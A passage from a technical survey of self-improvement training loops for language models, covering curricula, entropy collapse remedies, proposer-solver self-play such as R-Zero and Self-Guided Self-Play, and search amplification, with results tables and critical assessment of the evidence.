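4. After training, the loop updates the records of only some of the problems it sampled. If it sampled $m$ problems and the model's training accuracy is $\alpha$, it updates the first $m\alpha^2$ in the queue.

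The last step acts as a curriculum. At a training accuracy of 50%, only a quarter of the sampled problems, mostly the hardest ones, get new records and go to the back of the queue. The rest, which are easier, come up again in the next round. At 90% accuracy, 81% go to the back, and the repetition largely stops.

The queue orders problems by when the model last attempted them rather than when it last trained on them. Otherwise, a weak model would keep returning to problems it can't solve. Recording attempts requires no extra sampling, since the loop already checks each one.

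Koh and colleagues added the curriculum because harder problems produce more correct answers with bad reasoning. They had GPT-4o judge 100 accepted solutions per method on four datasets, and favouring hard problems raised the rate of flawed reasoning by 9% on average. They then tested the parts of AdaSTaR separately. The comparison loop samples at random and also continues from the previous round's model:

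| Sampling | Average accuracy, six datasets | Average without CLadder | Spread in how often each problem is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.9% | 72.2% | 1.72 |
| Balanced, no curriculum | 68.3% | 71.5% | 1.44 |
| AdaSTaR | 77.8% | 74.2% | 1.45 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the number of times each problem enters training. Balancing the problems reduced the spread by about the same amount with or without the curriculum, but accuracy improved only with the curriculum. Most of the drop in accuracy from balancing alone came from CLadder, where accuracy fell from 94.2% to 52.4%. Methods in this study tended to finish near one of those two levels on CLadder, so a single run could end near either. Without CLadder, balancing alone made little difference to accuracy, and the full method still gained 2 points.

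AdaSTaR had the highest or joint-highest accuracy on all six datasets, and used 59% less training computation on average than the most accurate competitor on each. Part of that reduction comes from stopping the sampling early. The scores are each method's peak over a run, so they somewhat overstate the accuracy of every method. The models had 3 billion parameters, except in some further tests on a 7B model.

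### HSIR: recovering solutions from failed attempts

Zhong and colleagues' own method, HSIR, gets more training data from attempts the loop would normally throw away. A model sometimes reaches the right answer partway through its reasoning and then changes to a wrong one. HSIR searches each failed attempt for a step that states the correct answer, cuts the reasoning off there and has the model write its final answer five times. It adds the correct results to the training data, up to ten solutions per question.

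Of the medical questions the model got wrong in all ten attempts, nearly 70% had at least one attempt that could be corrected by sampling a new ending. Sampling only the endings took about a quarter as long as generating full solutions.

This is also a lenient way to use an answer key. The medical questions have four options, and a solution that wavers may name several of them. In one rescued solution from the paper, the model argues for option C, then says the answer is "perhaps" D, and the solution is cut there because D is correct. Training on such a solution may teach the model to stop at a lucky guess, so an audit of rescued solutions should check the reasoning as well as the answer.

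HSIR also removes correct solutions that repeat themselves. It measures how much the model's internal representations vary over the course of a solution, and drops any solution that scores more than half a standard deviation below the average for its question. For Qwen2.5-1.5B after one round, the two parts contributed differently on the two tasks:

| Method | MedQA (medical) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
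| ReST-EM | 41.6% | 69.8% |
| With rescued solutions only | 44.5% | 70.7% |
| With the repetition filter only | 42.7% | 71.3% |
| Both (HSIR) | 45.3% | 71.7% |

Over three rounds, the averages for three Qwen2.5 models on both tasks were:

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReST-EM | 62.5% | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| HSIR | 62.5% | 69.2% | 70.7% | 71.3% |

HSIR's lead came entirely from the first round. Between rounds one and three, it gained 2.2 points and ReST-EM gained 2.6, so these runs give no sign that HSIR's gains last longer. A five-round test on MedQA with the 1.5B model does provide some evidence that they do. STaR and ReST-EM improved and then declined, while HSIR kept improving, though by less each round. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the other two methods overfitted to easy questions. Their version of ReST-EM drew only ten solutions per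 question, so its usual cap of ten had no effect. A tighter cap might have prevented some of the decline.

HSIR held up better than a standard loop outside its training task. After preference training on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the medical questions fell from 52.6% in the first round to 41.3% in the third with the standard loop, but stayed at about 53.5% with HSIR. Neither part of the method helps with questions where no attempt ever reaches the right answer.

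### Why entropy bonuses are hard to set

Online reinforcement learning updates the model so often that its samples can lose their variety within a few hundred steps. The obvious remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading out its token probabilities. The training objective becomes $J+\beta H$, where $J$ is the usual reward, $H$ is the entropy and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus.

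Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 4B model that answers questions by searching for information. Without a bonus for entropy, the model's average entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. A small bonus did not prevent this collapse. A large one made entropy explode, because the model could earn reward by being uncertain, and its output became incoherent. Verma argues that no constant bonus can work for long, because the pressure towards low entropy changes during training. A bonus that balances it at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400.

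That conclusion rests on one developer's runs with one agent. In *Internalize the Temperature*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried a small bonus of 0.001 on mathematics and saw no explosion, but the benefit was unreliable. Their 8B model's average accuracy rose by 1.2 points, but its pass@8, which a remedy for lost variety should raise, fell by 1.8.

Another approach, Clip-Higher, changes the update rule. GRPO normally stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 20% in a single update, so a token at 1% can reach about 1.2%. Clip-Higher raises the limit to 28%, which gives rare tokens slightly more room to grow. In Verma's runs, this delayed the collapse in entropy but did not prevent it. Entropy also collapsed in Yang and colleagues' runs, which used the 28% limit throughout.

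Verma had more success with Clip-Cov, which blocks the update on a tiny fraction of tokens, chosen from those with both high probability and high reward. Reinforcing these tokens concentrates the distribution most. Entropy oscillated less and less, then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750. The accuracy gains from the same period are hard to interpret, because the scores at step 750 came from tests of about 36 questions, with a margin of error of 16 points, and dropped by 7 to 11 points when Verma retested with 500 questions.

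High entropy is also not a goal in itself. In one of Verma's runs without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy moved erratically, and in another set of runs, low entropy accompanied real improvement. Entropy is useful as a warning to check pass@k and the variety among correct solutions.

### Policy reheating

Yang and colleagues let the collapse happen and then repair it. They call the method policy reheating. It trains the model to behave at normal temperature as it would at a higher one:

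1. Run reinforcement learning until entropy settles at a low level. In their mathematics runs this was below 0.08 nats per token. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)
2. Have the model write solutions. At every token, compute the probabilities that the same model would give at temperature 1.2.
3. Train the model to match those probabilities at temperature 1.
4. Stop once entropy has recovered to about 0.12 nats, which took 6 steps for a 4B model and 15 for an 8B model. Then resume reinforcement learning.

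If the model assigns a token probability $q$, the token's target is proportional to $q^{1/1.2}$. For two tokens with probabilities of 98% and 2%, the targets are 96.2% and 3.8%, so the rarer token becomes almost twice as likely but their ranking stays the same. Accuracy held steady during reheating. The benefit came afterwards, when reinforcement learning had more varied solutions to train on.

The team compared reheating with plain training, an entropy bonus and simply resuming with a sampling temperature of 1.2. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests, with eight attempts per problem:

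| Training | 4B accuracy | 4B pass@8 | 8B accuracy | 8B pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 29.4% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.6% |
| Entropy bonus | 29.9% | 44.0% | 35.4% | 49.8% |
| Higher sampling temperature | 30.9% | 44.7% | 35.9% | 52.7% |
| Policy reheating | 31.5% | 46.1% | 36.6% | 54.7% |

Reheating scored highest in every column, but its lead over the higher sampling temperature is small. Three of the five tests have only 30 problems each, and on the 8B model, nearly all of the 2-point lead in pass@8 comes from solving three more problems. Reheating also added 15% to 17% to the training time. Raising the sampling temperature needs no extra training stage, so it is sensible to try that first.

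Reheating may help more when problems are scarce. With only 2,048 training problems, entropy in the plain run fell below 0.04 nats, and the reward began to decline after about 200 steps. The reheated run remained stable. On programming tasks, reheating improved scores by about one percentage point.

Stopping the reheating at the right moment is essential because each step's target comes from the newly updated model, so the effect compounds. When the team continued reheating the collapsed 8B model, entropy stayed under control until about step 16, then climbed to 2.5 nats by step 31. When they applied the method to a base model that had not collapsed, entropy rose from 0.8 to more than 7 nats within 17 steps. They tested only one reheating per run, so nobody yet knows whether repeating it each time entropy collapses would keep a long run improving.

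## Supplying harder problems as the model improves

As a model improves, more of its training problems become too easy to teach it anything. It then needs harder problems, but it also learns nothing from problems that are far too hard. A developer can choose problems more carefully from an existing set, help the model with problems it can't yet solve, or train a model to write new ones.

### Why solve rates should stay in the middle

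In GRPO, how much a model learns from a problem depends on the training weights of its solutions. If solution $i$ earns reward $r_i$ and the group's average reward is $\bar r$, its weight is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

When the solutions are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the weights are zero. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that if a share $p$ of the $G$ solutions is right, the absolute values of the weights add up to $2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when half the solutions are right.

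Extreme solve rates also make mixed results rare:

| Chance of solving the problem | Mixed results in 8 attempts | Mixed results in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 96% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |

*SPEED-RL* (2025) proves that the useful part of an update becomes negligible compared with its random noise as the solve rate nears 0% or 100%. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the extreme case by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 190 MATH problems for which all 512 attempts had the same outcome. The reward signal vanished, and the penalty for diverging from the reference model dominated the updates.

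Filter-and-train loops have a similar difficulty. A problem the model always solves adds plenty of training data, but the filter rejects none of the solutions, so the model trains on its own unfiltered output.

### Curricula on a fixed set of problems

A curriculum changes the training problems as the model's ability changes. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) describes several ways to do this. The simplest generates solutions to every problem, then drops problems whose attempts all get the same result or whose solve rate falls outside a chosen band. The attempts on the dropped problems are wasted. AdaRFT avoids some of that waste by raising or lowering a target difficulty according to recent rewards. SEC learns which difficulty level is currently most useful, and another method favours problems with a high value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the solve rate.

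Solve rates go out of date as the model trains, so the loop has to keep measuring them. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) used the current model's solve rates to sort problems into bands and trained it on progressively harder bands. Moving to a moderately harder band could improve performance, but further increases in difficulty did not reliably help.

A curriculum of this kind eventually runs out of problems. Once the model has mastered every problem it can sometimes solve, only those it never solves remain, and most of these methods would discard them.

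### EvoCoT: making unsolved problems easier

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EvoCoT*, try to recover those problems by giving the model part of a solution. They collected the GSM8K and MATH training problems that a model failed in all eight attempts. A round then runs as follows:

1. The model sees a problem with its correct answer and writes eight lines of reasoning that lead to the answer.
2. The model reads the problem and each line of reasoning, without the answer key, and gives an answer. The loop keeps the reasoning if that answer is right.
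3. Reinforcement learning begins with the full reasoning in the prompt, so the model has little left to do.
4. The loop removes the last step of the reasoning, trains again, and repeats this until only the problem is left.

Showing a model the answer often produces bad reasoning, as happened in early trials of ReST-EM. Gradually removing steps partly protects against this, because by the end the model has to reach the answer without help.

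The team applied three rounds to models that had already been through GRPO. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |

Even the early gains are uncertain. By round two, Qwen2.5-7B had improved by 10 points on AIME 2024 and 7.5 on AMC 2023, but these tests have only 30 and 40 problems, and its MATH score had fallen by 3.2 points. Gains on the training problems are larger but carry over poorly to test problems. R1-Qwen-1.5B's score on the MATH training problems rose from 55.7% to 87.8%, while its score on the MATH test set rose only from 89.4% to 89.7%.

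Liu, Li and colleagues trace the plateau to the first step of the procedure. For some problems, the model can't write valid reasoning even when it has the answer. It produces reasoning for a different answer, or attaches the correct one to reasoning that doesn't support it. The answer key was wrong for about 10% of the problems that stayed unsolved, so checking a sample by hand is worthwhile before using more computation on them.

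### R-Zero and Absolute Zero

Proposer-solver self-play generates its own problems, so the supply need not run out. Later work most often builds on R-Zero and Absolute Zero, neither of which uses human-written training problems.

R-Zero alternates between training its proposer, called the Challenger, and its solver. The solver answers each new question several times. If $s$ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the proposer's reward is $\min(s,1-s)$, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the attempts give that answer. The solver then trains with its own most common answer as the answer key.

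Absolute Zero uses one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes short Python programs, and the solver predicts a program's output, finds an input that gives a certain output, or writes a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter checks the answers, so no majority vote is needed. If the solver succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, the proposer's reward is $1-s$, or 0 if $s$ is 0 or 1.

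*CompassPlay* (2026) reran Absolute Zero with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and tested how much the proposer's reward contributes. The scores are averages over three coding tests and five mathematics tests:

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Solver and proposer, rewarded for difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Solver and proposer, rewarded for usefulness | 58.4% | 50.4% |

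Most of the gain came from training the solver. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty added about 2 points on coding and nothing on mathematics, although the solver-only version was run only once and the others three times.

The last row is CompassPlay's own method. It estimates whether training on a new problem would help with 32 MATH problems that have human-written solutions. A gradient is the direction in which training would change the model's weights. If $g$ is the gradient for the new problem and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient for the human solutions, the proposer earns the cosine of the angle between them:

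$$r=\frac{\langle g,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

This takes extra computation. When both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, the lead over the difficulty reward was only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

### Why a reward for difficulty produces useless problems

A solve rate shows how often the solver succeeds but not why it fails. Suppose a solver answers a certain kind of simple question correctly 87% of the time. A proposer can join five unrelated questions of that kind into one problem, which the solver will get completely right about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). R-Zero's reward is highest at about that solve rate, and Absolute Zero's would be even higher for a longer list. The solver practices avoiding slips in long problems but has nothing new to learn.

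A problem can also be hard because it is defective. Python programs that depend on random ordering or on how the computer displays decimals are hard to predict because they have no stable output. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter in a coding loop modelled on Absolute Zero that admits a program only if it runs without errors and gives the same output twice. The starting model correctly predicted the output of 14% of test programs. With the filter, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71% under three combinations of rewards. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations tested, even when the solver's reward came from the interpreter.

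Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the problems matters more than reward design. Their results strongly support filtering but may understate how much a better reward could help. They define the proposer's reward to be highest for problems the solver never gets right, so it encourages the problems that the filter removes. In a simplified programming language where every program had one definite output, loops without the filter did not collapse when the solver learned from true outputs.

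In loops that rewarded the solver for agreeing with itself, a filter that let through 5% of the faulty programs widened the gap between that reward and true accuracy on the training problems from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on test programs fell only when the filter let through a much larger share.

### R-Diverse: comparing new problems with old ones

A proposer can also return to problems that earned a high reward in earlier rounds. R-Zero's penalty doesn't prevent this, since it compares only the wording of questions in the same batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to compare R-Zero's new questions with the most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share GPT-4o judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84% over the run.

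R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's basic loop and adds a memory:

1. A separate coding model translates each question into a Python function that would solve it, with generic variable names. A question about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels then produce nearly the same code.
2. Another model turns the code into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that a program can measure how similar two questions are.
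3. The proposer loses reward if a question is too close to any single earlier question, or too close on average to all of them.
4. The solver trains on a mixture in which 30% of the questions come from earlier rounds.

The averages on seven mathematics tests were:

| Base model | Method | Start | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
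| Qwen3-8B | R-Zero | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | R-Diverse | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

Five rounds is a short run, and the gains were already shrinking. The last two rounds added 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger one. They added almost nothing on the three tests of general reasoning.

The questions became harder. The base model solved 47.5% of a sample from round one and 39.0% of a sample from round five. Each round's solver still got about half of the next round's questions right, so the difficulty kept pace with the solver's ability.

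In the 4B run, removing the whole memory mechanism lowered the final score by 3.0 points, returning to the simpler similarity measure lowered it by 2.1, and removing only the replayed questions lowered it by 1.4. R-Diverse still treats the majority answer as correct, so it does not address the fall in label accuracy that *SPICE* found in R-Zero.

### The information-gain argument

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offer a general explanation for why self-play stalls. They consider a loop in which one model acts as proposer, solver and verifier. Their argument has four steps:

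1. All three roles draw on the same weights. Writing questions, answers and grades rearranges the information in those weights but does not add to it.
2. A model of limited size and with limited computing time can't use all the information it has. What matters for training is the part it can learn as a reusable pattern. The rest looks like noise to it.
3. Writing and checking a problem can be much easier than solving it. Multiplying two large primes is easy, for example, while recovering them from the product is hard. A model can therefore write problems it can't yet solve reliably, and training on them can turn apparent noise into patterns it can use.
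4. Once the model has learned those patterns, more data of the same kind teaches it little. Gains continue only if each round offers something new that the model is able to learn.

To define learnable information, they look for the model $P$ that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$, within fixed limits on size and computation:

$$P^\star=\arg\min_P\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

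The length of the best model, $|P^\star|$, measures the learnable patterns, and the second term measures what remains unpredictable. Very easy data scores low on both. Data that is too hard has few learnable patterns and a lot of apparent noise.

From this they derive three conditions for lasting improvement: the proposer and verifier must improve along with the solver, the model's size or thinking time must grow, and the loop must seek new information from outside.

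The four steps explain well why self-play can work and why its gains tend to fade. The claim that all three conditions are necessary is less certain, because Self-Guided Self-Play, described below, kept improving for 200 rounds with a model of fixed size and no new outside material after the start. Growth in capacity may eventually become necessary, but R-Zero stopped improving after three rounds for other reasons.

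Their experiments are small. They estimated how much learnable information data contained by measuring how much a model's prediction errors on it shrank with training. Stronger proposers wrote data with more learnable information, and tasks that required writing a program contained more than tasks about inputs or outputs. During self-play in the style of Absolute Zero, the amount fluctuated sharply instead of rising. This fits the argument, but they have not shown that a loop meeting all three conditions keeps improving. They caution that the measure is new and that not everything learnable helps with the target task.

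### Mixing new and replayed problems

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how to combine new problems with old ones. Its system, OPT-Zero, learns to turn a business problem described in words, such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost, into equations and code. The proposer writes the description, the equations and the code. Established optimization software solves the equations to get the correct answer, and the solver has to reach the same answer from the description alone.

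After training the proposer, each round selects problems as follows:

1. The solver attempts each new problem eight times.
2. The loop discards problems with no successes or eight successes. It labels the others hard (one or two successes), medium (three to six) or easy (seven).
3. The remaining problems enter a store with a limit on how many can share the same structure. When the store is full, easy problems leave first.
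4. The solver trains on a set with 80% new problems and 20% from the store. In both parts, the loop aims for 50% hard, 30% medium and 20% easy.
5. The results from training update the difficulty labels of the replayed problems.

The initial attempts use a lot of compute relative to what they yield. Over 15 rounds, the solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the proposer's valid problems. Jiang and colleagues reward the proposer for valid problems with correct code and meaningful links between the constraints, rather than directly for the solve rate. They also adjust the target complexity to match problems of medium difficulty.

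The full system raised the share of test problems that Qwen3-8B-Base solved across six benchmarks from 68.4% to 90.3%. Training only the solver raised it to 84.3%. Part of the gain probably comes from learning the required output format, because a 4B model rose from 16.8% to 89.9% with the same method.

The evidence for the 80/20 split is thin. Removing the store lowered the score to 83.2%, but it also removed the examples in the proposer's prompt. Favouring hard problems did work better than favouring easy or medium ones. R-Diverse gives cleaner evidence that replay helps, using a 30% share. A replay share of 20% to 30% is therefore a reasonable first setting, but neither study shows that it is the best one.

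### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran self-play for 200 rounds, far longer than most earlier studies. They began with a fixed set of theorems written in Lean and tried to prove as many as possible. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), has three roles:

- The solver writes proofs.
- The proposer, which they call the Conjecturer, reads a theorem that the solver has not proved and writes a related one that should be easier.
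- The Guide scores each new theorem for its relevance to the unproved one and for how clearly it is stated.

All three start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model built for Lean proofs. The Guide stays fixed during the run, while the other two train separately. The 3,323 target theorems came from a public collection of mathematics problems that software had translated into Lean. The team removed theorems that existing provers could prove easily and, as far as they could, those that translation errors had made false.

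In each round, the proposer writes one theorem for each unproved target. The solver then attempts each target and each new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver gets a reward of 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one, apart from a penalty for very long attempts. It trains only on theorems it proved in at most half of its attempts.

The proposer's reward multiplies two scores:

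$$R=R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}$$

If the solver proves a new theorem in a share $s$ of its attempts, then $R_{\text{solve}}=1-s$. The score is zero if the solver never proves the theorem, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The Guide rates relevance from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 0 or 1, where 1 means that the theorem includes unnecessary assumptions. Then

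$$R_{\text{guide}}=\max\big(0,\ \text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\big)$$

except that any theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 scores zero. The examples below have no redundant assumptions and are not among the easiest 30%:

| New theorem | Relevance | Complexity | Proofs in 8 attempts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and fairly simple | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 |
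| Unrelated but simple | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.875 × 4 = 3.5 |
| Related but convoluted | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.875 × 0 = 0 |

The formula penalizes complexity more reliably than irrelevance, since a simple but unrelated theorem still gets a high score. The loop rescales the rewards within each batch before training the proposer.

The Guide's original model followed the scoring format only 54.7% of the time, so the team fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini. They also read the proposer's theorems during a long trial run and revised the Guide's instructions whenever they found a new flaw. The Guide therefore reflects human knowledge of how this proposer tends to fail.

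### What 200 rounds achieved

SGS outperformed reinforcement learning on the target theorems alone. In fewer than 80 rounds, it passed the level at which a fitted curve predicted reinforcement learning would plateau. The curve for SGS levels off at 67.1% of the targets. Bailey and colleagues describe this ceiling as 7% higher than that of reinforcement learning, but don't say whether they mean percentage points or a relative difference. The ceiling for reinforcement learning would be about 60% if they mean percentage points, or 63% if they mean a relative difference.

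Reinforcement learning alone left 1,346 theorems unproved after 4 million attempts. SGS proved nearly 10% of these by 8 million attempts, which suggests that the new theorems helped it prove targets that direct practice did not. However, the comparison favours SGS because the team chose theorems that one reinforcement learning run had failed to prove. A second reinforcement learning run would probably have proved some of them too.

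The 7B model proved more targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times larger, but the larger model had only four attempts per theorem. The 7B model got credit for any theorem it proved at least once during a run that included training on these same theorems, and it took about 6.3 million attempts to pass the larger model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the 7B model is the better prover, though it does show how much a long search with training can achieve on a fixed list of problems.

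### What each part contributed

The team removed or replaced one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Theorems proved | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% | New theorems stayed about as long as the targets |
| No Guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% | New theorems became long and convoluted |
| Frozen proposer | Fewer than without the Guide, but more than reinforcement learning | The solver soon mastered what the proposer could write |
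| No unproved targets in the prompt, and no Guide | No better than reinforcement learning | Many new theorems were hard but useless |
| CISPO, a relative of GRPO, to train the solver | No better than CISPO without self-play | The solver lost entropy and the proposer lost its reward |

Showing the proposer an unproved target made the biggest difference. Self-play had no benefit without targets or a Guide. Targets alone gave it a ceiling of 65.5%, well above reinforcement learning, and adding the Guide raised the ceiling by 1.6 points.

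Without the Guide, the new theorems drifted until, late in the run, more than 80% had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove many more of these theorems than of the full system's, which gave it more training data, but it proved fewer targets than the full system did.

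The number of useful new theorems fell over time when the proposer was frozen. A fixed collection of synthetic problems would have the same weakness. The proposer has to keep learning, which also makes the drift possible.

CISPO failed because the solver became too predictable. Its solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, where the proposer gets no reward, so the proposer stopped learning. In the full system, training only on theorems proved in at most half the attempts kept the solver's entropy stable. A proposer therefore can't make up for a solver that has lost its variety, and the previous section's methods for preserving variety matter even more in self-play.

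CompassPlay's tests on the same 3,323 theorems show why the choice of target matters. Its proposer started from theorems the solver had already proved, and got a larger reward when the new theorem's proof would train the solver in a similar direction. The easiest way to get that reward was to repeat the original theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a novelty score cut that share below 0.5%. SGS is less exposed to copying, because a copy of an unproved theorem is usually just as hard to prove and so earns nothing.

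With the novelty score, CompassPlay proved 2,031 target theorems in 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 for a reward based on difficulty alone. Each method was run only once, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### How the fitted ceiling works

Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets proved so far. After $C$ attempts, the predicted share is

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

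Here $R_0$ is the share at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of attempts at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how quickly the curve approaches the ceiling. The team fitted $A$, $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ by least squares, leaving out the first 100,000 attempts, when progress is unusually fast.

Curves with different ceilings can look almost the same for a long time. In this invented example, both start from $R_0=45\%$. The first curve has $C_{\text{mid}}$ at 1 million and $B=1$, and the second has $C_{\text{mid}}$ at 1.4 million and $B=0.8$:

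| Attempts | 0.5 million | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 8 million | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First curve | 52.3% | 56.0% | 59.7% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 67% |
| Second curve | 52.6% | 55.8% | 59.3% | 62.5% | 65.0% | 70% |

The curves never differ by more than half a point in the range a developer could observe, but their ceilings are 3 points apart.

The team tested the fit by refitting the curve 100 times, each time on a random half of the data. The estimated ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and the team advises caution about differences smaller than that. Removing the last 30% of the data lowered the ceiling by 1.6%, about as much as the Guide's advantage. Both tests use a single training run, so they don't measure variation between runs. The better evidence for the Guide is that SGS stayed ahead throughout training and its theorems remained readable.

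Another limitation of the cumulative share is that it can never fall, so it would not show if a model forgot how to prove earlier theorems. Here the solver's pass@8 on the targets also rose steadily, so forgetting does not seem to have been a problem.

The targets were also the training problems, so the results provide little evidence of how well the model would prove new theorems. That is acceptable if the goal is to solve a particular list of open problems, but a developer who wants a generally better model needs a separate test set. Self-play is also unusually easy in Lean because Lean checks every proof, so a new theorem needs no answer key. In programming, the proposer would also have to write reliable tests, and in most other fields the loop would have to rely on a fallible judge.

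### What to track when a model writes the problems

A proposer's average reward is a poor guide to its usefulness, because the reward can rise while the problems get worse. Four other measurements are more informative:

- **Solve rates.** If fewer new problems have mixed results, the proposer is no longer keeping up with the solver, or the solver has lost its variety.
- **Repetition.** New problems need comparing with those from all earlier rounds and with the examples in the proposer's prompt.
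- **Form.** A steady increase in length or in the number of separate conditions is an early sign of artificial difficulty.
- **Progress on fixed targets.** These should be real problems that the developer wants the model to solve, with some kept out of training.

If the supply of usable problems grows while progress on the targets slows, the proposer has probably drifted, as it did in SGS without the Guide. Reading 20 or 30 of its latest problems is a quick check. The one-round trial suggested for old data can also compare training on the proposer's problems with training on the original targets alone, to show whether the proposer justifies the computation it uses. The computation used to write and test new problems should count towards the total.

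## Searching harder in each round

Harder problems help a loop only if the model solves some of them, which depends on how extensively the loop searches for solutions. Search here means any form of amplification, from drawing many samples to exploring a tree of partial solutions.

### How much a round can teach

A round can teach the model only what the search finds beyond the model's ordinary output. The simplest search draws independent samples. If each has a chance $p$ of solving a problem, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$:

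| Chance per attempt | Found in 64 attempts | Found in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1% | 47% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 10% |

On a problem in the top row, 64 attempts raise the success rate by only 10 percentage points over a single attempt. As the model learns from the solutions that search finds, more problems move to the top of the table. The unsolved ones are at the bottom, where 64 attempts seldom find a solution, so the gain from a fixed budget shrinks. A larger budget increases the gain again. With 1,024 attempts instead of 64, the chance of solving a problem with a one-in-a-thousand success rate per attempt rises from 6% to 64%.

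Training can substitute for a larger search budget. If practice on other problems raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.1% to 1%, 64 attempts find a solution 47% of the time. The same formula applies to wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, which also become more likely with more attempts, so harder search needs a more reliable verifier, as the next section explains.

### From expert iteration to AlphaZero

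This use of search comes from board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration, in which a neural network learns from one tree search and then guides the next towards promising moves, so the search improves along with the network. The resulting program beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion, at the game Hex.

Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which started from random play and was given only the rules. Silver and colleagues report that within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go and defeated a world-champion program in each.

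Two features of these games help explain why the gains continued for so long. First, the rules provide an exact simulator, so a program can list every legal move, play out any line and determine who won. Searching harder therefore can't produce a false win. Second, the model plays against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Games stay evenly matched, and nobody has to supply harder problems.

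Most language tasks have neither an exact simulator nor an opponent that improves along with the player. Lean comes closest to an exact simulator, since it checks every proof step, and unit tests at least check a finished program. For reasoning in ordinary prose, no program can list the legal next steps or determine what a half-finished argument is worth. A fixed set of problems doesn't get harder as the solver improves. The proposers in the previous section stand in for the opponent, but unlike a chess opponent, which can win only by playing better, a proposer can earn its reward with useless problems.

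The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) calls mathematics an ideal testbed for tree search because its solutions are verifiable. Some of the methods it covers are meant to add features that the games already have. One restricts the model to more sensible steps, much as rules restrict a player to legal moves. Others train a model to estimate the value of a partial solution, using only final outcomes as training data.

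### SOAR: retraining after search flattens

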